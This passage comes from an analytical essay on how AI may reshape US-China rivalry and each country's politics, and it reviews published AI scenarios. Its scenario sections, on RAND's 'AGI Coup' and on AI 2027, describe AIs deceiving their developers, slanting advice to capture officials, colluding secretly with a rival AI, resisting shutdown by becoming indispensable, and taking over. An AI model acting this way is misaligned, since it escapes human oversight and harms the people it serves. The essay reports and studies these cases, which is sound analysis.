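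AI could strengthen or weaken each of the seven characteristics. Mazarr noted that the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek produced an outpouring of national pride in China, which could feed ambition. But people who let AI do their thinking, or who expect it to take their jobs, may lose ambition. A small group could then become very productive while the rest of society became passive. Mazarr worries most that AI will deepen distrust and division in the United States, which may not have decades to adjust, as Victorian Britain did.

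### Where the two routes overlap

If Ding and Mazarr are even partly right, the external route depends partly on domestic politics. Even a regime that AI leaves unchanged can determine how much power its country gets from the technology. For example, the United States might become stronger relative to China because American companies face fewer political controls and so adopt AI faster. That effect would be external, since neither regime changed, but a difference between the regimes would explain its size.

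In other cases, neither route alone explains the effect on the rivalry. For example, AI surveillance might let a Chinese leader do without independent-minded officials. Those who remain might then stop reporting failures and companies might avoid risky experiments, leaving the economy weaker after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The United States could then drive a harder bargain. Here AI affects the rivalry by changing the regime, which in turn changes the country's relative power. If either stayed the same, the effect would disappear. Something similar could happen in the United States if AI-generated distrust left Congress unable to fund power lines, schools or the navy.

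## How rivalry changes the rivals' own political systems

A rivalry can change the political systems of the states involved. In 1978 the political scientist Peter Gourevitch named this effect "the second image reversed". The second image was Waltz's term for explaining war by the domestic systems of states, and Gourevitch asked how war, military danger and the world economy shape those systems. Competition over AI would have this effect if it led Congress to give the president more power, or gave Xi Jinping a reason to take more. Farrell, Newman and Wallace instead expected AI to change each regime from within.

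### War and the making of states

The German historian Otto Hintze argued in 1906 that military danger had shaped Europe's governments. Prussia had open land borders, so its rulers built a large standing army, created a bureaucracy to fund it, and broke the power of the noble assemblies that had controlled taxes. England was protected by the sea and could rely on a navy. Navies are of little use for coercing people at home, and Parliament survived.

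"War made the state, and the state made war," the sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975. War made states stronger, but whether they became freer depended on who held the money and men rulers needed to fight. In Tilly's later work, rulers of peasants and landlords mostly used force, as in Russia. Rulers who needed loans and taxes from city merchants had to bargain, because merchants could hide or move their wealth. These bargains helped give representative assemblies their power.

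A few American companies own most of the country's advanced chips and employ most of its leading AI engineers, and private investors supply most of the money. The US government therefore has to bargain with those companies more than with ordinary citizens, and by Tilly's reasoning, the companies will get the concessions. The Chinese government can command its firms more easily, but it also needs entrepreneurs and researchers, some of whom could leave.

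### Why Cold War America did not become a garrison state

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that constant danger of war could bring "specialists on violence" to power, even in democracies. He imagined officers who knew how to run factories and manage public opinion. They would make everyone work, and would keep using the language of democracy after democracy itself was gone. He called this a garrison state and presented it as a possibility to guard against.

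The Cold War brought four decades of such danger, but the United States did not become a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) attributes this to Americans' distrust of central government, interest groups that shared it, and a constitution that gave them many places to block policies. President Truman asked for universal military training, but Congress never passed it. The government bought most of its weapons from private firms instead of making them itself. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly because they cost less than a huge army. Military spending fell from about 14 percent of national output in 1953 to about 5 percent in the late 1970s. Friedberg thinks these limits helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union by leaving the American economy more productive.

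The rivalry still had lasting effects on American government. A 1947 law created the Central Intelligence Agency, official secrecy expanded, and the FBI spied on and harassed political dissenters. The rivalry also created some pressure to expand rights. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against school segregation, partly because racial discrimination helped Soviet propaganda.

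Friedberg's explanation is less reassuring about AI than about the Cold War. Taxpayers and potential conscripts resisted mobilisation then because it would have raised their taxes or forced them to serve. Competition in AI needs few conscripts, and investors have put up most of the money voluntarily. Planned data centres do affect people who live nearby, and many have objected, but they are a much smaller group than those who pay income tax or have a son of military age.

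### The race as an argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) describes a bargain that many American politicians and companies have proposed, in which the United States gives up safety rules now, wins the AI race, and regulates later from a position of strength. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state laws could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models.

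The argument has had mixed success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order among the measures that keep America ahead.

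Abiri argues that the bargain makes sense only if the lead will last, rules slow companies down enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty development takes away. He is especially doubtful that the lead will last. On one popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. That ranking records which answers users prefer, so it is weak evidence about ability in hacking or weapons design, where even a few months' lead might be valuable. Abiri's case is stronger against abandoning rules permanently than against delaying a particular one.

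Companies would have reasons to oppose regulation even without a foreign rival. Abiri cites Mark Zuckerberg, whose notes for a 2018 Senate hearing on privacy included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

In at least one case, though, fear of China may have changed a policy. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight in May 2026 because of concerns that it could weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later he signed one that lets the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The companies would have wanted a shorter period anyway, so fear of China may explain only part of the cut of about two thirds.

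China has made a narrower version of the same trade. Its 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept censorship, security assessments and algorithm registration. Abiri concludes that Beijing removed obstacles to speed without loosening its ideological control.

American policy may also be responding to a race that China has not fully joined. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a belief about China has been changing American rules, and it could persist even if the evidence no longer supports it.

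### The Manhattan Trap

A government could also respond to a race by taking over the technology. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended pursuing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a project could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

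Katzke and Futerman begin by accepting what supporters of a race to superintelligence believe, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other military. A system that could defeat the Chinese army could also defeat any American institution that tried to restrain its controllers. Those controllers would be a small group, whether a company's executives, the head of the project, or part of the security establishment. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. Developers could try to make the system put the constitution above its operators' orders. Working out how to do this would take time and public debate, and a secret race allows little of either. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any institution could check so much power.

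Fearon's nuclear objection weakens the case for the project more than it weakens this warning. If China's nuclear weapons would still deter a United States armed with superintelligence, the project could not achieve the dominance that was supposed to justify it. But American courts and voters have no comparable deterrent against their own government.

Supporters of an American lead reply that somebody will build the technology and that it matters a great deal who does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a government project would at least answer to a chain of command, Congress and the courts, while a private company's chief executive would not. He also argued that a comfortable lead would leave time to slow down when safety required it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies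 use AI to gain military superiority. In January 2026 he added that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic rivals.

Some invented numbers can illustrate the two sides' disagreement. Suppose that without a crash project, the United States has a 70 percent chance of reaching superintelligence before China. If American democracy has a 95 percent chance of surviving an American win and a 20 percent chance of surviving a Chinese one, its overall chance of survival is about 73 percent. A crash project that raises the chance of an American win to 90 percent improves democracy's overall chance of survival only if the risk that an American win ends democracy at home stays below about 22 percent. If nuclear deterrence would give American democracy an 80 percent chance of surviving a Chinese win, the acceptable risk falls to about 8 percent.

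Katzke and Futerman think both governments would prefer to hold back if each trusted the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine.

Those payoffs are for whole countries, but rulers make the decision. A leader who expected to control the winning system might value racing alone at 15, and would then race whatever the rival did. The project could appeal to a president or a general secretary because it would concentrate power, which is also what makes it dangerous for a democracy. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation is therefore strongest where other people can restrain the ruler, but a race would weaken those people.

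### The White House Accord

So far the US government has asked private companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document calling for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord refers only vaguely to future laws.

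The accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. Each company has promised that by 31 December it will form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

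Basu presents the accord as a response to an alarming run of safety failures at American companies. Rivalry did not cause it, though it may help to explain why the accord was so mild, since Trump worried about losing the American lead. But this administration had opposed AI regulation from the start, and might have preferred a voluntary pact even if China had no AI industry.

Three days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump did not want the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. A month earlier, The Star reported that he had blamed China for Americans' anger about data centres, a claim the residents disputed. If they were right about their own motives, he was using the rivalry to dismiss a domestic complaint.

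The accord may matter more for who supervises AI than for what it requires. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An intelligence chief overseeing a civilian industry is the kind of arrangement that concerned Lasswell. For now the task force has little power, because the companies can ignore it. If Congress made the pledges compulsory and left the same people in charge, the president would gain considerable control over the industry.

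### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a contract negotiation. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, with two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act, declaring the company essential to national security, or to designate it a supply chain risk, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Pentagon chose the supply chain risk designation, and Anthropic sued.

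The courts have since disagreed, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

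Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. This is a reasonable concern, since a commander would be in serious trouble if the software blocked such a use during a battle. It is a good reason to buy from someone else, which the Pentagon could do because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted its terms. It is a weaker reason to give an American company a label that, as Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* notes, the government had normally applied to opponents such as China. Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as indispensable and the other as a danger.

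Competition with China probably increased the military's demand for AI, but it does not explain the punishment. The government's stated reasons were military readiness and the president's authority over the armed forces, and the immediate conflict was with Iran. Rivalry did play a part in the law behind the Washington case, which Congress passed in 2018 when it was worried about Russian and Chinese suppliers such as Kaspersky and Huawei. The government later used that law in a dispute with an American company. An emergency power can remain in law long after the danger that prompted it has passed, and a later government can use it for other purposes.

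Friedberg thought private ownership of industry helped keep the American state limited during the Cold War. The Supreme Court supported that limit in 1952, when it ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The Anthropic case tests whether a company can still refuse the government's terms without suffering for it. The company has won once and lost once, a weaker result than the steel companies' victory in 1952. Still, no Chinese company could expect to sue the People's Liberation Army and win.

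### China's export controls and state-led AI

China has controlled exports of some AI technology since August 2020. On 14 August that year, Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Two weeks later, Beijing extended its list of restricted technologies to cover software that recommends content by analysing users' data. Companies need a government licence to export anything on the list, so ByteDance could no longer sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm to an American buyer without Beijing's permission.

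Rivalry is a more convincing cause here than in either American case. The change came two weeks after Trump's order and gave Beijing a say in the sale. But it affected the Chinese government's actions more than the regime itself. The Communist Party already had many ways to pressure a Chinese company, and the longer list added a legal procedure for blocking this kind of sale.

China's state-led AI programme began before Washington introduced broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, trace it to a 2017 national plan and a task force that coordinated 15 ministries. In 2022 the government began a project to move computing work from the crowded east coast to western provinces with more land and energy. By mid-2024 the state had invested $6.1 billion directly in eight computing clusters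 and attracted another $28 billion. Rivalry may have increased the spending, but the state's methods were similar to those it had used two decades earlier to move water north and electricity east.

A reorganisation in March 2023 comes closer to a change of regime. The party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission, which gave its leaders more direct control over research policy and left the science ministry with less. Officials said this was because China faced severe technological competition and foreign attempts to hold it back. The United States had introduced its chip controls five months earlier, which is consistent with that explanation. However, the reorganisation also gave the party more control over finance and over its work with private companies and social groups, where American pressure was a much weaker reason. Xi had been moving power from the government to the party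 for a decade. Competition with the United States probably made this step easier to justify and may have brought it forward.

### Are the two systems growing more alike?

In the 1960s some economists, including Jan Tinbergen and John Kenneth Galbraith, thought the American and Soviet systems were converging because modern industry required planning and expert managers everywhere. In 1964 Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington argued instead that the two political systems had different foundations and would probably stay different. The systems did stay different for the next quarter-century, until the Soviet one collapsed.

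There is again some evidence that the two systems are converging. The American government has taken a stake in Intel, restricted chip exports and punished an AI company that resisted it. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the government brought 24 technology companies together to discuss the Genesis Mission, Trump's order directing the Energy Department and other science agencies to adopt AI. Kalra and colleagues report proposals for the United States to use more central direction to supply AI with electricity. They cite a 1,287-mile Chinese power line that was built in less than three years and a 732-mile American line that took more than 15 years to reach construction. China has relaxed some rules for AI companies and has its own technology export controls.

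Most of this convergence is in policy tools, and it does not extend to how each country chooses and restrains its rulers. Americans voted in congressional elections in November 2026, and a judge ruled against the Pentagon that summer. Nothing similar has happened in China. Even the two countries' administrative systems remain very different. McBride (2025) argues in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* that competition will reward states that rebuild their bureaucracies around AI, but finds that the United States has no clear vision for doing so, partly because of its federal system and its citizens' beliefs about what government should do. China already runs an effective digital government and sells parts of it abroad.

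If the United States moved much further towards Chinese methods, the rivalry would be more likely to intensify than to ease. Having more similar systems might make each government less afraid of subversion, but China learns a good deal about American intentions from congressional hearings, lawsuits and leaks, and a more secretive American government would make those intentions harder to judge. In the bargaining model, this makes the two sides more likely to disagree about what each would fight for. Companies that governments treat as security assets also do less business across the Pacific, so fewer influential people would lose money from a confrontation. If China instead moved towards the American system, with more people in Beijing able to restrain the leader, the rivalry would probably become safer, but neither country's recent measures point in that direction.

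### Why the two routes are hard to separate

Suppose a Chinese breakthrough in AI frightens US leaders, and Congress gives the president emergency powers over data centres and AI companies. Fewer people can now resist the president, who therefore takes bigger risks over Taiwan. The sequence started with a shift in relative power, as in the external route. But the rivalry would have worsened less if Congress had refused, and that difference belongs to the domestic route.

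An observer who saw only the outcome could not tell how much each route had contributed. If hostility between the two countries and the concentration of power in Washington had each risen by 2 points on some scale, two explanations would fit equally well.

| | Regime affects rivalry | Rivalry affects regime |
|---|---|---|
| AI's direct effect on concentration of power | 2 | 1 |
| AI's direct effect on hostility | 1 | 2 |
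| Effect of one on the other | Each point of concentration adds 0.5 to hostility | Each point of hostility adds 0.5 to concentration |
| Total rise in each | 2 | 2 |

The domestic route accounts for half of the new hostility in the first explanation and none in the second, although the regime has changed by the same amount in both. Both effects could also operate at once, and each increase would then reinforce the other.

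The order of events is limited evidence of whether the rivalry changed a regime or the regime changed the rivalry, because governments act on what they expect. If Washington concentrated power in 2027 to prepare for a Chinese breakthrough that came in 2029, the regime would have changed first, even though fear of the rival caused the change. An event that at first changed only the regime or only the rivalry would be better evidence. For example, if a leader died suddenly and the successor had to share power, each country would still have the same number of chips and missiles, so a change in the rivalry over the following months would be much easier to trace to the regime.

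## How published scenarios treat domestic politics

Scenario writers can separate the domestic and external routes by changing one country's regime while keeping its chips and missiles the same, but few have tried. In the best-known scenarios about AI and the great powers, power moves from one country to another, or from people to machines, while the American presidency and the Chinese Communist Party change little. *AI 2027* is the main exception, but even there the party falls only after China has lost the contest.

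### RAND's eight scenarios

The broadest set of scenarios comes from RAND. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures, which they chose for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. They drafted a few scenarios from the existing literature, then tested and revised them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They also borrowed from assumption-based planning, a RAND technique for identifying a plan's assumptions and the early signs that one is failing.

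The paper warns that most of its interviewees were experts in AI, so its scenarios may give too much weight to technical matters. The interview questions had a similar slant. They covered what would happen if private companies led AI development or if the US government took it over, but none covered a change of leadership in either country.

Pavel and colleagues arranged the scenarios by how centralised the development of AGI is and whom it empowers.

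| | Empowers the US | Empowers US adversaries | Weakens both | AGI is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "Cold War 2", AGI stays so expensive that only large states and companies can build it, and the United States and China end up with roughly equal systems. The scenario counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear military and economic edge. Autonomous drones, submarines and cyberweapons make an accidental clash over Taiwan or the South China Sea more likely. AGI transforms both societies, but the same kinds of rulers stay in charge, so the scenario follows the external route almost entirely. Pavel and colleagues suggest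 remedies, such as openness about AI projects and unofficial talks between experts, that would make sense whoever governed the two countries.

Regime type matters much more in "Authoritarian Advantage", though mainly as a fixed advantage for China. In the scenario, AGI suits centralised rule, much as Wright forecast in 2018. Surveillance identifies dissidents with near-perfect accuracy, and robots replace low-skilled workers. The United States suffers disinformation, unemployment and unrest, and withdraws from the world. Pavel and colleagues also assume that AGI would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", so an autocrat would get honest advice.

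That assumption is doubtful, since fear, censorship and flattery can distort an AI adviser's reports too. AI could then give China's leader much firmer control at home but no better idea of how a war over Taiwan would go. Such a rival would be more dangerous than the well-informed autocracy in the scenario, but none of the eight scenarios includes one.

In "The AGI Coup", companies and armed forces hand more and more work to AGIs that have goals of their own. The systems cooperate, become too useful to switch off, and eventually dominate the world. Both governments lose power, so their rivalry no longer matters much. Pavel and colleagues do not describe how the takeover would happen, and they leave out the more familiar kind of coup, in which a president or company chief uses obedient AI to seize power.

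In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", Beijing sees the American lead in AI grow while export controls hold back its own progress. Beijing considers using force, perhaps against Taiwan, for reasons like those that led Japan to attack in 1941. The scenario stops at the threat of war, and Pavel and colleagues note that China's nuclear weapons and trade ties might restrain it in a way that nothing restrained Japan. They list "faltering regime control" among Beijing's main fears, so a weakening Chinese leadership helps cause the crisis. But they do not ask whether weakness would make those leaders bolder or more cautious.

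In "The New '90s", the US government takes direct control of AI development because the technology favours attackers, and other countries fall more than a year behind. Pavel and colleagues assume that good policy keeps AGI from weakening the US government or undermining its legitimacy. They don't consider that a government with sole control of AGI could become too strong for Congress and the courts to restrain. They also classify outcomes by national power, so if a president used AGI to cancel an election and America's lead over China grew, they would still classify the outcome as one in which AGI empowered the United States.

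The experts they interviewed worried that a few states or companies might gain enough power to threaten democracy, but that concern did not become one of the variables that separate the scenarios. An earlier RAND paper, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), has a similar gap. In one of its four scenarios, the US government nationalises computing power, data centres and advanced algorithms. The paper traces the effects on other countries, including an arms race, but not on the presidency.

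### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND also runs exercises in which people respond to a scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one called Two Moonshots. Participants act as senior officials in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser and recommend a course of action to the president.

They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

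Participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies, and discussed giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to hold back China's programme or speed up America's, while those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

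Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended the most aggressive responses. According to Predd and colleagues, these responses would mean "short-circuiting" the government's traditional processes. The exercise was designed to study policy towards AGI, but this result also concerns the American political system, because fear of a rival gave officials a reason to bypass the procedures that normally slow a president down. The exercise ends with advice, so it can't show whether Congress or the courts would allow this.

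The scenario barely covers Chinese politics. Its opening report treats China's $200 billion AGI programme as a decision by the party as a whole, but that money could pay for a determined sprint, a compromise between factions, or a leader's attempt to keep provinces and state companies loyal. A sprint might justify an urgent American response, while a programme designed mainly to distribute money might never produce AGI.

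### Scenarios based on who is ahead

CNAS gives domestic politics a more definite place. In *Superpowers and AGI*, its researcher Jacob Stokes relies on what he calls "informed speculation", and counts "downstream political effects" among his five mechanisms for a shift in power. He then examines the choices that governments would face in four phases:

- Both countries are pursuing AGI.
- One is on the cusp of it.
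- One has it and the other does not.
- Both have it.

Domestic politics can affect what happens in any phase, but the phases depend only on technology. With equally good AI, China would be in the same phase whether its leader shared power or ruled alone. For domestic policy, Stokes recommends cushioning AGI's effects on society so that people do not turn against each other. That might make a democracy more stable, but it would not by itself preserve anyone's ability to restrain a president.

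Leaving regimes out of such a scheme keeps the number of scenarios manageable. If either country can be ahead, the four phases become six situations. Specifying whether each country's leader is effectively constrained multiplies those six by four, to 24. Few people would read 24 scenarios, so an author has to hold something fixed.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) has only two scenarios, and American policy determines which one happens. In one, Washington tightens chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and democracies lead in AI. In the other, it does neither, and China catches up or even takes the lead. Anthropic thinks that acting now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from these policies, since the Chinese companies are its competitors.

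The paper names "resilience", a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic transition, as one of four fronts in the competition, but then sets it aside. It also argues that powerful AI could free autocrats from their dependence on human enforcers, and gives this as a reason to keep China from leading. But American presidents depend on human enforcers too, so a scenario in which democracies win the race needs to explain how the winner remains a democracy.

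RAND has also built an economic model of AGI competition that leaves politics out. It tracks the gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and sometimes capital between a leading and a following economy. With the same starting gaps, it would give the same result for the United States and China as for two democracies.

### Who holds power in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story with two endings. The team started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and rewrote the story many times until they found it plausible. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent. By late 2027, AI does most of OpenBrain's research, and staff discover that their best model has been deceiving them. The company's oversight committee must decide whether to slow down.

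In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its next model becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials, who soon feel they cannot work without it. It steers them by slanting its advice and trading favours. Congress and the presidency still exist, but the people in them no longer make the real decisions. A Chinese AI wins its own government's trust in much the same way. The two systems then arrange a peace treaty that serves their own goals, and in 2030 the AI they designed together kills nearly everyone.

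In AI 2027, American domestic politics affects the rivalry, though the scenario does not dwell on this. In November 2027 the Chinese leader offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a pause, partly because he fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. A president who needed Congress's approval to continue, or who was more afraid of the voters, might have accepted the offer. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, the officials and executives who decide whether to slow down would also lose power by doing so, which gives them another reason to keep racing.

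In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four for caution. The president uses the Defense Production Act to make the five companies trailing OpenBrain shut down their AGI projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. Control passes to an enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president.

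In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, some members of the committee daydream about taking over the world. To restrain one another, the members require the full committee to approve any change to the AI's rules, and they let every member read the others' conversations with it. These safeguards work only if the members are independent. If the president could replace anyone who objected, letting everyone read the records would not help much.

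By the 2028 election, the committee has an AI that could probably decide the result. It gives both parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because a member might expose any favouritism. The vice-president's opponent proposes putting the AI under congressional control, and the vice-president replies that Congress would be too slow. The vice-president wins easily, helped by a popular treaty with China. Americans still choose their president, but an unelected committee decides how fair the contest will be. The public version of the AI also has secret instructions to make people feel better about AI.

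The Chinese regime lasts until 2030. DeepCent's AI has secretly agreed to let the American AI overthrow the party in exchange for a slightly larger share of the resources in space. When pro-democracy protests break out, China's own AI systems sabotage the crackdown, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. The party falls because China has lost its contest with the United States. In the American case, the rivalry and domestic politics affect each other. The race leads to the committee's creation, and the president and committee can then choose a strategy of defeating China without asking Congress.

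*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) changes one domestic feature of the story by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. A president who wanted to control the technology would have to win over or shut down three companies with comparable AI.

### How the authors' dates have changed

*AI 2027* described roughly the path its authors thought most likely, but did not predict that everything would happen by 2027. Their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland in *AI 2027*. They have since moved these estimates both earlier and later. One milestone they track is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*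 (2026).

In summer 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. China's lag of about six months still looked roughly right. In the story, Beijing also starts to merge its companies' AI research by mid-2026, but the update found no sign of that.

Even a modest delay would change who made the decisions. If events unfolded at 75 percent of the original pace, the committee's vote would move from autumn 2027 to around mid-2028, and the treaty with China from July 2028 into 2029. A new president will take office in January 2029, so one president would decide whether to slow down and another would make the deal. The treaty would also come too late to help the vice-president win the 2028 election.

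The summer update also states that the team's forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them easier to compare with technical evidence, but removes one of the main ways politics could affect the dates. The team has addressed that possibility separately. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it was calling for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Over ten years, the United States would hold at least two presidential elections and the Chinese Communist Party two congresses, so it would be much harder to justify assuming that either regime stays the same.

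### What each study allows to change

The table shows what can happen to each regime in the scenarios above, and the main route by which AI affects the rivalry.

| Study or scenario | American regime | Chinese regime | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues: Cold War 2 | Fixed | Fixed | External |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Same institutions, less trust | Firmer control, better-informed leader | Mostly external, partly domestic |
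| The AGI Coup | AI takes power | AI takes power | Neither |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Fixed | Leaders fear losing control | External |
| Predd and colleagues: Two Moonshots | Officials may bypass normal procedures | Fixed | External; rivalry may change the US |
| CNAS | Open to political effects | Open to political effects | Both |
| Anthropic: both scenarios | Fixed | Fixed, with more repression if China catches up | External |
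| Kokotajlo and colleagues: race ending | AI captures the government | AI captures the government | Domestic at first, then neither |
| Slowdown ending | A small committee controls AI | Party overthrown in 2030 | Both; rivalry changes both regimes |

### Regime changes that scenarios rarely explore

None of these scenarios follows a Chinese leadership that weakens while the outcome of the rivalry is still open, though this could easily happen. Xi Jinping is 73 and has no obvious successor, and AI could add mass unemployment or a serious policy failure to the party's problems. A weak leader might take greater risks over Taiwan because a retreat could end in overthrow. But the same leader might be unable to get the army to fight, or to keep a bargain that the army disliked. A useful study would include a scenario for each case.

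A less constrained American president is almost as rare in these scenarios. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes closest, but the committee's safeguards hold. In a darker version, the president would control the AI alone, and Beijing would have to rely on one person's promises. The two countries might reach agreements more quickly, because the president could lift export controls without consulting anyone, but Beijing would know that the president could restore them the next day.

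The two changes could also happen together. Suppose American intelligence reports the same $200 billion Chinese programme as in Two Moonshots, and only the regimes differ.

- If the Chinese leader is secure and the American president is constrained, Beijing can see the programme through, and Congress has time to question any drastic response.
- If the Chinese leader is weak, the programme may exist mainly to buy support from provinces and state companies. It could collapse without any American action.
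- If the American president is unconstrained, sabotage could begin within days, before analysts have worked out whether the 12-month target is realistic.
- If the Chinese leader is weak and the American president is unconstrained, the United States might attack a programme that was about to fail. The Chinese leader might then retaliate to avoid looking weak at home.

Each country's AI and missiles are the same in all four cases, so any difference in the outcome comes from domestic politics. Scenario writers could also test changes that would make the rivalry safer, such as a successor to Xi who had to share power, or a Congress that took back control over decisions about war.

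The usual focus on technology and power may partly reflect the intended readers. RAND and CNAS write largely for American policymakers, who can change export controls but have little say over who governs China. A better justification is that if AGI is only a year or two away, most political institutions will not change much before it arrives. But some could change quickly. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the American government hands control of AI to a small committee within weeks.

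### What scenarios can establish

Scenarios are most useful for finding the assumptions a conclusion depends on. "The New '90s" looks like a success for the United States only if the government that controls AGI remains accountable. Anyone who doubts that assumption can rewrite the story without it and see which parts still make sense. Scenarios that give dates can also be compared with events. *AI 2027* has Beijing merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened by then.

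Scenarios do not provide probabilities. Two of RAND's eight scenarios favour the United States and two favour its adversaries, but this split results from the design of the grid and is not evidence of how likely each outcome is. Six runs of an exercise can show which arguments people make in a crisis, but not how often a real president would act on them.

Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The slowdown ending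 of *AI 2027* requires a close vote, a government takeover, a fair election and a secret bargain between two AIs, and each event lowers the chance that the whole story comes true.

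## How to forecast the rivalry when the regimes may change

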